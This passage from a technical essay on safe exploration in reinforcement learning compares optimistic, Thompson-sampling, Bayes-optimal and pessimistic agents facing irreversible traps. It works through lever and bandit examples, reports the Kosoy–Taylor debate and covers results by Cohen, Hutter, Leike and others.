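With γ = 0.9999 and 51 readings this is about 0.005, and with γ = 0.999999 and 81 readings it is about 0.00008. If n grows slowly enough as γ approaches 1, both terms go to zero. The prior is therefore learnable, even though a bad lever does the same damage as before.

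An optimist still fails here. It assumes that the lever is good, so reading the gauge would only delay its reward, and it pulls at once. Thompson sampling doesn't read the gauge either, because it acts as if the hypothesis it has drawn were certain, which leaves nothing to learn from a reading. If the gauge gave a free reading after every safe step, the posterior probability that the lever is good would usually fall quickly when the lever was bad. At p = 0.01, Thompson sampling would then pull a bad lever with a probability of at most about 7 per cent. But it would still pull on the first step with probability 0.01, however patient it was, so its regret would not go to zero.

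These agents therefore have two separate problems with traps. Some priors are not learnable by any policy, and others are learnable only if the agent gives up some reward to gather information before it commits itself, which neither optimism nor Thompson sampling does. It is also hard to tell which kind of prior one has. Kosoy states that checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

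### Asymptotic optimality

One response is to ask for less than low regret. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter proposed asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work with two versions of it. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the difference

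V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ)

goes to zero with probability 1 as time passes. Here hₜ is the history up to step t, and V* and V^π are the best achievable value and the policy's own value from that history onwards. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. It need not be an MDP, it may change over time, and it never resets. For weak asymptotic optimality, the difference only has to go to zero on average over time.

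In a bandit whose arms give a reward two thirds and one third of the time, a strongly optimal agent chooses the better arm with probability approaching 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse arm forever, as long as it does so less and less often.

An agent in a trap can satisfy both versions of asymptotic optimality, just as Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents count as optimal after a bad pull of the lever. Learnability is stricter because it counts reward from the first step as γ approaches 1, while asymptotic optimality allows any loss before the limit. Kosoy therefore prefers guarantees in the limit of patience, where γ approaches 1, and objects that a limit in time gives up most of the utility.

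Even this weak standard takes a lot of exploration. An agent that explores at random with probability 1/t can miss something it could observe only at increasingly rare moments. Cohen and colleagues describe three agents that meet the standard. The first, a weakly optimal version of Thompson sampling, follows each sampled environment for longer and longer periods. It never stops drawing the true environment, because the posterior probability of the truth does not go to zero. BayesExp, also weakly optimal, explores whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq, which is strongly optimal for ordinary discounting, explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain. Neither BayesExp nor Inq subtracts anything from that gain for the damage that exploring might do.

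### The price of trying everything

If the lever is good, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually pull it, since otherwise it would fall short of optimal by 0.5 forever. Before the pull, a bad lever gives the agent exactly the same observations as a good one, so the agent will also pull a bad lever with probability 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind. They assume that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and that its value in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1. They call the second assumption No Heaven. It allows the agent to receive the highest reward infinitely often, but not on nearly all the steps that count most toward its value.

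Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event with probability at least ε by following a fixed, computable plan for a fixed number of steps. For weakly optimal agents, an event that never happens may remain accessible, but not in a situation that occurs on a positive fraction of all steps.

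Most of the work is in showing that the agent must try everything infinitely often:

1. Suppose that a situation keeps recurring, but the agent follows some plan in it only five times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent follows the plan a sixth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. This environment is computable, and everything the agent observes is consistent with it.
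4. In the second environment, the agent could have a value of 1 every time the situation recurs. Its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, because of No Heaven.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in all of them.

The same argument works for any finite number in place of five. If the event is the agent's destruction and stays accessible, the agent follows the fatal plan repeatedly, and its probability of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, its probability of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than one in 20,000.

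This explains "destroyed" in the paper's conclusion that such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot that could no longer bring about its own destruction would have lost much of its ability, and they mention that psychiatric hospitals know a pen is enough for a patient to do it. They grant that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the ability. The mathematics does not distinguish an agent that has lost the use of its limbs from one that has put every dangerous object safely out of reach, so "incapacitated" is a debatable interpretation. The theorem also does not specify when the event will happen, so an agent could run for longer than anyone cares about before it does.

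Cohen and colleagues conclude that the problem of safe exploration is fundamental and will not fade as AI improves. They have shown this for agents that must be asymptotically optimal in every environment. But the proof relies on demanding optimality even in an environment where an action that seemed pointless leads to very high reward on the sixth try. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not meet this standard, because he thought it unlikely and never tried.

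The theorem does not apply to agents that are not asymptotically optimal. One such agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent with discount factor γ = 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a prior probability of one half of giving 0 forever; otherwise it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The chance that it gives 1 from the start is one in four, so trying it once on the first step, and returning to the safe action if it gives 0, raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent does better to stop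 exploring for good.

If the other action starts to give reward after the agent has given up on it, the agent misses a reward of 1 forever, but by then it puts the chance of this at only 1 in 103. In exchange, it does not have to try everything. The theorem does not imply that such an agent will survive, since the agent may still judge a fatal gamble worth taking or have a misleading prior. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor.

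### Assumptions that avoid the impossibility

No policy can succeed at Heaven or Hell, so every positive result depends on an assumption that rules it out. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups.

Most theorists assume that the agent can recover from every error. The analysis of PSRL gives it periodic resets, and the analysis of UCRL2 places it in an environment with a finite diameter. Plaut and colleagues put in the same group guarantees that compare the agent only with what is still possible after its past errors. An agent that enters hell counts as successful by that measure, because all its actions are equally good from then on. They object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They think that training an agent only in a laboratory where every error is recoverable doesn't fully answer the objection, since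 a sufficiently general agent will meet unfamiliar situations once it leaves.

Other theorists give the agent prior knowledge. The agent may know from the start exactly which actions cause a catastrophe, or it may know one completely safe policy and get periodic resets. The gauge is another example, because the agent knows in advance that reading it is harmless and how often it is right. Somebody has to supply this knowledge, and an error in it can do as much harm as a mistake by the agent.

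A third, smaller group of theorists lets the agent ask a mentor for help, so it can learn about a dangerous action without taking it.

### Is the real world nearly free of traps?

People cannot reset their environment and started with little knowledge of physics, yet they have learned a great deal without destroying themselves. Kosoy debated why with Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an online discussion of Kosoy's 2018 research agenda.

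Kosoy hypothesised that humanity avoids traps mainly because its environment is favourable. A single person or small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history would then very roughly resemble learning in episodes, with each life as an episode. She added that in billions of years evolution had never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth.

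Taylor replied that people avoid traps by thinking, citing nuclear deterrence and the phasing out of ozone-damaging CFCs. She pointed out that most species have died out and that foreseeable technology could kill nearly everyone. She accepted that a learner needs some assumption about its environment, but thought it should be about how knowledge generalises (for example, that physical laws are the same everywhere) rather than how hard it is to cause destruction.

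Kosoy then refined her proposal, suggesting that a learner might be able to explore each new layer of reality safely by using what it learned from earlier layers, just as people know enough to reject nuclear war without starting one as a test. Taylor asked what a posterior-sampling agent would do if it gave a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial. It would start one with 5 per cent probability in each learning period, as in the lever example with p = 0.05.

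Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or greatly reduce its probability, because the agent's initial policy would lose much more value if that hypothesis were true. She sketched a formula that reduces a hypothesis's prior weight exponentially with the regret the agent's policy would have under it. This would keep the agent from pulling an unlikely lever, but it lowers a hypothesis's probability because the agent would do badly if it were true, rather than because of evidence against it. Taylor called the formula a hack because it assumes that the environment is kind in general, not in the specific ways that people have reason to expect.

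Kosoy and Taylor also disagreed about what to conclude from a version of Heaven or Hell. Kosoy described a panel with two buttons, one leading to heaven and one to hell, and asked which assumption should exclude one of the two possible worlds. Taylor would exclude neither. She preferred to give up asymptotic optimality and have the agent maximise expected utility under a fixed prior. Kosoy worried that this would not explain why intelligence works so well in the actual world. An agent that thinks lifting its left arm might send it to hell never lifts the arm, so it never learns otherwise. Early experimenters with electricity and chemicals arguably could not have been sure that their experiments wouldn't destroy the world, but they went ahead. Taylor answered that evolution selects the priors that work from among many, though she agreed that someone still needs to explain why a simple prior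 does well in this universe.

Their views had moved closer by the end. Taylor listed features of the world that make traps avoidable, including that most effects of an action stay local and fade, and that small things often serve as models of large ones. Kosoy found the list reasonable overall, and interpreted several items as special cases of one assumption, that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole as long as nobody applies "too much optimization power" to it. That condition is a serious limitation. It may well have held for a chemist in 1800, but an agent far more capable than any group of people could break it. Taylor did not expect a learner that relies on such assumptions to be safe to run in the real world.

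## Bayes-optimality: the standard the rule is measured against

Taylor's preferred standard, maximising expected utility under a fixed prior, has a clear advantage over vanishing regret because an agent can meet it even where there are traps. No policy can bring regret to zero in the lever example, but for any given p some policy has the highest expected reward. Kosoy has called approximating such a policy the only obvious requirement to place on an agent whose prior contains traps. She also had this standard in mind when she suggested that her rule might be a good enough approximation.

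### Beliefs as part of the state

An agent that doesn't know its MDP can plan as if it did, provided it counts its own beliefs as part of the state. The resulting model is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, define it for an agent that knows the true environment is one of a finite list. Each state of the new MDP is a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the environment and b is the agent's current posterior. If the agent takes action a, the environment moves to state s′ with probability

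P_b(s′|s,a) = Σ b(μ) · P_μ(s′|s,a),

which is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule then gives the new posterior b′. The agent can calculate all of this in advance, so its ignorance about the environment has become ordinary chance within a known MDP.

The best achievable value in this MDP satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

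V(s,b) = max over a of [(1 − γ) · r(s,a) + γ · Σ P_b(s′|s,a) · V(s′,b′)].

A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. The equation has no bonus for exploration. An informative action gets credit because it leads to a better-informed b′, from which the agent can expect to choose better actions.

A bandit with two pulls left is small enough to solve by hand. (The same construction works for uncertain rewards, with the reward as part of the observation.) Arm A gives 0.5 on average. Arm B pays out either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and the agent gives the higher rate a probability of 0.4, so B's expected reward is 0.44. Pulling A twice gives 1. If the agent starts with B, it expects 0.44 from the first pull. A payout, which has probability 0.44, raises B's expected reward to about 0.636, so the agent pulls B again. Otherwise it goes back to A. The total is

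0.44 + 0.44 × 0.636 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 1.00.

At a probability of 0.4, the agent gives up 0.06 on the first pull by trying B and expects to recover 0.06 on the second, so at any higher probability it should try B first. With more pulls left, it should do so at lower probabilities too. With only one left, it should choose B only if the probability is above 0.5. UCB1's bonus depends on how often the agent has pulled each arm, so it stays the same however many pulls are left.

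### The value of information

An observation's value of information is the expected value of acting optimally after seeing it, minus the expected value of acting optimally without it. This excludes any loss from making the observation, which the agent can compare with the gain. For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has seen. It is zero if no possible result would change what the agent does.

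In the lever example without a test, the agent can pull the lever immediately, for an expected value of p, or take the safe action forever, for a value of 0.5. Waiting to pull gains nothing because the safe action provides no information. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls on the first step if p is above 0.5 and never pulls if p is below 0.5.

Now suppose the agent can buy a test that reveals the truth about the lever, at a cost of c in long-run value. After the test it pulls a good lever and leaves a bad one alone, so its expected value is

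p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 − c = 0.5 + 0.5p − c.

The test is worth buying if this is more than the larger of p and 0.5, which means c must be less than half the smaller of p and 1 − p.

| p | Best value without a test | Value with a free test | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The test is worth most at p = 0.5, where the agent has no idea which action is better. At p = 0.9 the agent would pull the lever without testing, so the test helps only in the one case in ten where the lever is bad. It then gains the agent 0.5, which makes the expected gain 0.05. If running the test reduces reward by more than that, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the untested lever and accepts a 10 per cent chance of receiving nothing forever, a risk that a pessimist would refuse.

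The last column also gives the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal agent when it has no test. At p = 0.01 this is 0.005, the same as the figure for never pulling in the previous section, because regret compares the agent with one that knows the true environment from the start. The Bayes-optimal agent's regret therefore always equals the expected reward it would gain from knowing the true environment before it begins.

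The reward an agent gives up to run a test matters less when the agent is more patient. A single loss of 100 units of reward lowers the agent's value by 100 × (1 − γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 the agent should run the test if p = 0.5 but not if p = 0.9, while at γ = 0.9999 it should run the test in both cases. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, a test that loses a fixed amount of reward becomes worth running as γ approaches 1.

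One reading from an imperfect test can be worth nothing even when two are worth something. Suppose p = 0.9 and the agent has the gauge from the previous section, which is right 80 per cent of the time. After one "bad" reading, the probability that the lever is good is still about 0.69, so the agent pulls the lever whatever the gauge shows, and a single reading does not change what it does. Two "bad" readings, which occur with probability 0.1, lower the probability to 0.36. The agent then leaves the lever alone and gains 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, so a pair of readings is worth 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.014. An agent that asked only whether the next reading was worth having would never take the first one. The Bellman equation avoids this mistake because it also counts the value of what the agent could do after the first reading, including taking another.

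### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Information sometimes arrives without any effort by the agent. Suppose the manufacturer will announce after ten steps whether the lever is good, and that γ = 0.99. The first ten steps carry about 9.6 per cent of the total weight. At p = 0.6, pulling at once is worth 0.6. Waiting gives 0.5 for ten steps and an expected 0.8 from then on, for a weighted average of about 0.77. The agent should wait unless p is above about 0.91, whereas without the announcement it should pull whenever p is above 0.5.

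If a bad pull affected only the step on which the agent made it, it would lower the agent's value by 0.005, while a good pull would bring the higher reward ten steps earlier. The agent should then pull at once if p is above about 0.095. The announcement is the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone raises the threshold from 0.095 to 0.91.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about investment in 1974, and Claude Henry made it in another paper the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. A preserved area can still be developed later, but development is irreversible. A planner who compares only the average benefits of the two choices will develop too readily, because this ignores the value of being able to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher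 called that value quasi-option value, and Henry called the resulting bias towards caution the irreversibility effect.

The planner's caution comes entirely from maximising expected benefit, not from an assumed dislike of risk, and it disappears if the planner will learn nothing by waiting. In the original lever example the agent learns nothing by waiting, so at p = 0.6 it should pull immediately. A pessimistic agent would take the safe action at p = 0.6 whether or not an announcement is coming.

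### When searching isn't worth it

Bayes-optimality also differs from optimism and Thompson sampling in environments without traps. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues give an example with n + 1 arms in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of the other n arms always gives 1 and the rest always give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1.

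In an example with n = 100, ε = 0.005 and a horizon of 100 steps, every hidden arm is equally likely to be the good one. Finding it would gain the agent 0.005 per step, or at most 0.5 in total. A failed pull loses 0.995, and 99 of the 100 hidden arms fail. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls arm 1 on every step, even though a better arm is certain to exist, and has a regret of 0.5.

An optimist expects 1 from each untried hidden arm, which is more than 0.995, so it tries them one after another. Thompson sampling does the same in random order. Either agent fails about 50 times on average before it finds the good arm, so its regret is about 50, a hundred times the Bayes-optimal agent's. For a horizon of n steps, Leike and colleagues give a regret of εn for the Bayes-optimal agent and n/2 for Thompson sampling.

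Under each hypothesis, some hidden arm is better than arm 1, so Thompson sampling never pulls arm 1, just as it never reads the gauge. It can therefore miss the best action under uncertainty, which may not be the best action under any single hypothesis.

The search loses about 50 in total reward, so a gain of 0.005 per step makes up for it after roughly 10,000 steps. When the horizon is much longer than that, the Bayes-optimal agent searches too, and Thompson sampling's extra loss becomes a small fraction of the total reward.

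Leike and colleagues also describe a case in which Thompson sampling comes very close to Bayes-optimality. Suppose the agent's list of hypotheses includes the average prediction of the whole list as a hypothesis with probability close to 1. Thompson sampling then draws this hypothesis nearly every time and acts as the Bayes-optimal agent would. For the lever with p = 0.01, the added hypothesis would be that a hidden mechanism makes a pull succeed with probability 0.01, and the best response to that is the safe action. Adding this hypothesis leaves the expected rewards and the Bayes-optimal policy unchanged but makes Thompson sampling much safer. Thompson sampling's performance therefore depends on how its designer divides uncertainty into hypotheses.

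### Dependence on the prior

Everything above takes p as given. If an agent starts with p = 0.4 and the lever is actually good, it never pulls, loses 0.5 on every step, and sees nothing that could change its belief. Its policy is still Bayes-optimal. Bayes' rule corrects a bad prior only through observations, and the prior helps determine which observations the agent makes.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 how far this can go. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of their proof for AIXI and similar agents, which uses what he calls a dogmatic prior. To build one:

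1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Give each hypothesis a twin that makes the same predictions as long as the agent follows this policy, but in which the agent receives 0 forever after its first departure from it.
3. Give the twins together a share 1 − ε of the prior, and the original hypotheses the remaining ε.

While the agent follows the chosen policy, each hypothesis and its twin predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most ε, because it yields 0 under all the twins and at most 1 under the originals. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects a reward of 0.02 per step from doing nothing will do nothing, even if acting would earn a reward of 1 under every original hypothesis.

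Leike concludes that Bayes-optimality over all computable environments is subjective, because a suitable prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy almost perfectly, including a terrible one. Nobody would write anything as contrived as the twins into a prior on purpose. But the agent in Kosoy's debate with Taylor has the same problem on a smaller scale. It never lifts its left arm because its prior includes the hypothesis that doing so leads to hell, and a large prior might contain many such hypotheses that its designer never noticed.

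An optimist is immune to the dogmatic prior. The original hypotheses remain consistent with its data, so it acts on the most promising one and soon finds that it doesn't go to hell. It can do this because it ignores how improbable a hypothesis is, which is also why it pulls the lever at p = 0.01. Ignoring probabilities thus protects the agent from an overly pessimistic prior but exposes it to real traps. The same observations are compatible with both situations, and the agent has only its prior to distinguish them.

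Even with a reasonable prior, a Bayes-optimal agent can fall short. The previous section described a Bayesian agent that stops exploring for good and may miss a later reward. Leike recounts Laurent Orseau's proof that every Bayes-optimal agent over all computable environments has this problem in at least one of them, where it stays 0.5 below the optimal value forever. No such agent is therefore asymptotically optimal. In the proof, exploring forfeits nearly all the reward within the agent's horizon. Whether this is a flaw in the agent depends on how desirable asymptotic optimality is, and Cohen and colleagues showed that it can lead an agent to destroy itself.

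Bayes-optimal agents become asymptotically optimal in finite MDPs where the agent can always get back to every state, if its horizon grows with time. Exploring everything again then takes up a shrinking share of the horizon, so an expected temporary loss cannot deter the agent forever. Leike notes that if the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these MDPs.

### How hard it is to compute

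The Bellman equation is usually impossible to solve in full. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, note that the number of belief states grows exponentially with the length of the history the agent retains. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 4²⁰ histories of 20 steps, or about a trillion. Some lead to the same posterior, but in most problems far too many distinct posteriors remain for a full solution.

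Bandits are an exception. For independent arms and discounted rewards, John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the agent can calculate one number for each arm separately and pull the arm with the highest number. The method requires the other arms to stay unchanged while the agent pulls one. A lever that changes the reward of every other action violates that condition, just as it broke the argument for optimism.

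Kosoy has tried to establish what is feasible in principle for MDPs. She considers an agent with an explicit list of hypotheses, each a complete MDP, and counts an algorithm as feasible if its running time is polynomial in the number of states and hypotheses. This standard is lenient, and she concedes that an algorithm meeting it may be practical only for a small number of small MDPs.

Without traps, PSRL is asymptotically Bayes-optimal, meaning that its expected value approaches that of the Bayes-optimal policy as γ approaches 1. This follows from its regret bounds. The Bayes-optimal policy's Bayesian regret is no larger than PSRL's, so if PSRL's goes to zero, the gap in expected value between them does too. Leike and colleagues prove a related result for Thompson sampling in environments that need not be MDPs. They assume recoverability, which means that an agent can follow even the worst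 policy for a time, switch to the best one, and from then on expect almost as much as if it had followed the best one throughout. Under this assumption and mild conditions on the discounting, regret per step goes to zero.

With traps, PSRL loses this guarantee, and Kosoy asked on a theoretical computer science forum whether another polynomial-time algorithm could replace it. The hardness results she knew of covered only stochastic MDPs and ruled out only exactly Bayes-optimal algorithms. She later reported that a reply had more or less settled the question. The problem is NP-hard even for deterministic MDPs, and the worst-case error of a polynomial-time approximation is at least of order 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses.

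That statement rests on Kosoy's report of the reply. The 1/N is a lower limit on the error, so it rules out smaller errors but does not guarantee that any algorithm gets that close. The limit also weakens as the list of hypotheses grows.

One can see why a limit of this kind must exist from a simple construction, based on a classic NP-hard problem called satisfiability. An instance is a list of N clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. It translates into a learning problem as follows:

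1. The agent passes through one state for each variable and chooses "true" or "false" in each.
2. It has N equally likely hypotheses, one for each clause.
3. Under a given hypothesis, the first choice that satisfies its clause takes the agent to a state with reward 1 forever. Any other choice takes it to the next variable.
4. If the agent gets past the last variable, it receives 0 forever.

Along the way, the agent observes only that it has not yet succeeded, so any deterministic policy amounts to a fixed list of choices. When γ is close to 1, the policy's expected value is approximately the fraction of clauses its choices satisfy. The Bayes-optimal value is therefore close to 1 if some list satisfies all the clauses, and at most 1 − 1/N otherwise. An efficient algorithm that always came closer than 1/N to the Bayes-optimal value would thus solve satisfiability efficiently, which computer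 scientists widely believe is impossible.

The trap in step 4 is essential. If the agent returned to the first variable instead, it could choose "true" everywhere on the first pass and "false" everywhere on the second. Every clause is satisfied by at least one of these assignments, so the agent would always reach the state with reward 1, and the planning problem would no longer be hard.

The construction also suggests that 1/N understates the difficulty. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that when every clause has exactly three variables, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists whose clauses can all be satisfied together from lists where no choice satisfies much more than 7/8 of them. Applied here, his result puts the worst-case error at nearly 1/8, regardless of the number of hypotheses.

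These hardness results concern the worst case and don't show how often the problems an agent actually meets resemble the hard ones. The lever example takes one line of arithmetic to solve. Brunskill, in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, considers agents whose environment is one of a finite set of possible worlds, as in Kosoy's setting, and finds that one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently in many such problems. In her experiments, that policy performed substantially better than a leading algorithm with a different kind of guarantee.

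### Practical approximations

Dagan, Becker and Sunberg (2025) let an agent hold several hypotheses about how its environment works and plan over its beliefs with a sparse tree search, which examines a sample of possible futures. They also propose a reward function that balances identifying the correct hypothesis in time against doing well at the underlying task. A designer would have to set that balance carefully when the environment contains traps, because pulling the lever also identifies the correct hypothesis.

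Another approach is to train a neural network with memory on many simulated environments drawn from the prior. If training goes well, the network acts approximately as a Bayes-optimal agent would. Its mistakes during training do no real harm because they happen in simulation. But the approach depends on the simulations including the traps the agent will meet later.

Arumugam and Singh reduce the number of beliefs by grouping similar posteriors and planning as if each group were a single belief. In the lever problem, treating p = 0.49 and p = 0.51 as the same belief lowers expected value by at most 0.01. They also define an information horizon, the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know its environment whatever policy it follows. A short information horizon makes planning easier, because afterwards the agent only has to solve an ordinary MDP. In the lever problem the horizon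 is infinite, because an agent that never pulls the lever never learns which environment it is in, even though a single pull would reveal it.

Asmuth and Littman apply Monte-Carlo tree search to the belief-space MDP. This method simulates many possible futures, focusing mostly on the promising ones. It can handle traps without a special rule because the simulated futures include those in which the lever is bad, but the search has to go deep enough. With the gauge at p = 0.9, a search that stops after one reading assigns the reading no value and selects pulling the lever.

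Kolter and Ng published a much simpler algorithm in 2009, which adds a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried and reduces it as the posterior becomes more certain. They prove that, with high probability, the agent performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee doesn't cover those earlier steps, when the agent may fall into a trap. At p = 0.45 the Bayes-optimal agent leaves the lever alone, but a bonus that adds more than 0.05 to the value of pulling it makes this agent pull it. If the lever is bad, the guarantee still holds, as Sunehag and Hutter's does after a bad pull.

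## Pessimism: what it protects and what it gives up

A pessimistic agent lowers its value estimate for any action whose results it is unsure of, whereas Kolter and Ng's algorithm adds a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. Pessimism keeps the agent away from uncertain actions whether they are good or bad, so the agent doesn't learn which they are.

### Forms of pessimism

A strict pessimist judges each policy by its value under the least favourable hypothesis on the agent's list, and follows the policy for which this value is highest:

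max over π of min over μ of V^π(μ).

The probabilities of the hypotheses play no part in this. A hypothesis counts in full until the agent's observations rule it out.

In a bandit, the agent can be pessimistic about each arm separately by subtracting UCB1's bonus from its average reward instead of adding it. This gives a lower confidence bound, the lowest average that is still plausible given the arm's record. Arm A, which paid out on 6 of 10 pulls, has a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.70 = −0.10. Arm B, which paid out on 1 of 2, has one of 0.5 − 1.58 = −1.08. The pessimistic agent pulls A because its lower bound is higher, whereas UCB1 would pull B.

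In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) let the designer choose how pessimistic the agent is. Their agent selects hypotheses in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then applies the worst-case rule only to those hypotheses. In the lever example, with β at 0.5 or more, the agent pulls only if p is greater than β. If p = 0.97, an agent with β = 0.95 pulls the lever and an agent with β = 0.99 does not.

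Like Thompson sampling, this form depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. Suppose the designer splits the good hypothesis into 97 versions that differ only in the colour of a light, each with probability 0.01. The bad hypothesis, at 0.03, is now the most probable one, so the agent with β = 0.95 takes it into account and leaves the lever alone, although p is still 0.97.

### Risk aversion and overestimation

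Pessimism concerns what the agent doesn't know, while risk aversion concerns chance. Suppose again that the agent knows the lever will lead to 1 forever with probability 0.6, and to 0 forever otherwise. The agent has only one hypothesis, so a pessimist compares the expected 0.6 with the safe action's 0.5 and pulls. A risk-averse agent might rate a long-run reward of v at √v. It then rates pulling at 0.6 and the safe action at √0.5, or about 0.71, so it refuses. The choices reverse at the original lever with p = 0.99. The risk-averse agent rates pulling at 0.99 and pulls, but the strict pessimist refuses because the bad hypothesis is still possible.

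Some algorithms guard against bad luck even when the agent knows its environment. Cohen and Hutter cite Heger's 1994 algorithm, which maximises the worst possible return in a known MDP. They also cite 2003 experiments in which Gaskett found that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning also use the word "pessimism" for a way of correcting overestimated values. Their agents estimate the values of actions with neural networks, and these estimates contain errors. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated, and it then uses the inflated value to train its other estimates. An algorithm called TD3 counters this by training two networks and using the lower of their estimates. Its designers wanted accurate estimates and stable training, not protection from harm. But low estimates also reduce exploration,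 as other forms of pessimism do.

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) compares an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same algorithm on two simulated robots. The optimistic version did better at making a two-legged "cheetah" run, and the pessimistic version did better with a one-legged hopper. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore let the agent learn how optimistic to be. It treats several degrees of optimism as the arms of a bandit, picks one for each episode, and favours those that were followed by an improvement in reward. This works because a bad choice spoils only one episode, whereas an agent at the lever has no series of trials in which to learn that it should be more cautious.

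### Pessimism at the lever

A strict pessimist prefers the safe action at any p below 1, because a bad lever would leave it with 0, so it never learns whether the lever is good. At p = 0.99 its Bayesian regret is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, the same as the optimist's at p = 0.01. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls at once and has a regret of 0.005.

A strict pessimist never reads the gauge. If the lever is bad, the most the agent can get is 0.5, which it gets without reading the gauge. Each reading uses a step that would have yielded 0.5, so any policy that includes a reading has a worst case below 0.5. At γ = 0.9999, 51 readings would have reduced the agent's regret from 0.495 to about 0.005. The optimist also skipped the gauge, but because it assumed the lever was good.

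Cohen and Hutter's version can at least use evidence that doesn't reduce its reward. Suppose that p = 0.5, β = 0.99, and the gauge gives a reading after every safe step with no loss of reward. Each "good" reading multiplies the odds that the lever is good by four, and each "bad" reading divides them by four. Once "good" readings outnumber "bad" ones by four, the posterior probability of a good lever is 256/257, or about 0.996, so the bad hypothesis drops out of the agent's set and the agent pulls the lever. The agent still wouldn't give up any reward for a reading while the bad hypothesis remains in the set.

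An agent that minimises worst-case regret would behave differently. Never pulling the lever has a regret of 0.5 if the lever is good. Tossing a fair coin to choose between pulling on the first step and never pulling has an expected regret of 0.25 under either hypothesis, which is the lowest possible worst case. The agent would therefore toss the coin, even though pulling might leave it with nothing. A pessimist instead maximises its worst-case reward and doesn't count the reward it might be missing.

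### Errors that leave no evidence

A pessimistic agent tends to avoid the actions it underestimates, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct its errors. An optimistic agent collects that data because it tries the actions it overestimates. This difference also appears in the mathematics of the two rules.

Suppose the agent's estimate for each arm *a* is off by at most b(a). A pessimist chooses the arm with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus b(a). The true value of the chosen arm is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best arm's lower bound. That in turn is at least the best arm's true value minus 2b(best arm). The pessimist therefore loses at most

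2 · b(best arm).

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, believe this inequality was already folklore and note that its logic is that of the regret proofs for UCB. An optimist, who chooses the arm with the highest upper bound, loses at most

2 · b(chosen arm).

Each time an optimistic agent pulls its chosen arm, the limit on its loss shrinks. A pessimistic agent's loss comes from uncertainty about an arm it isn't pulling, and its pulls don't reduce that uncertainty unless pulling one arm provides information about another.

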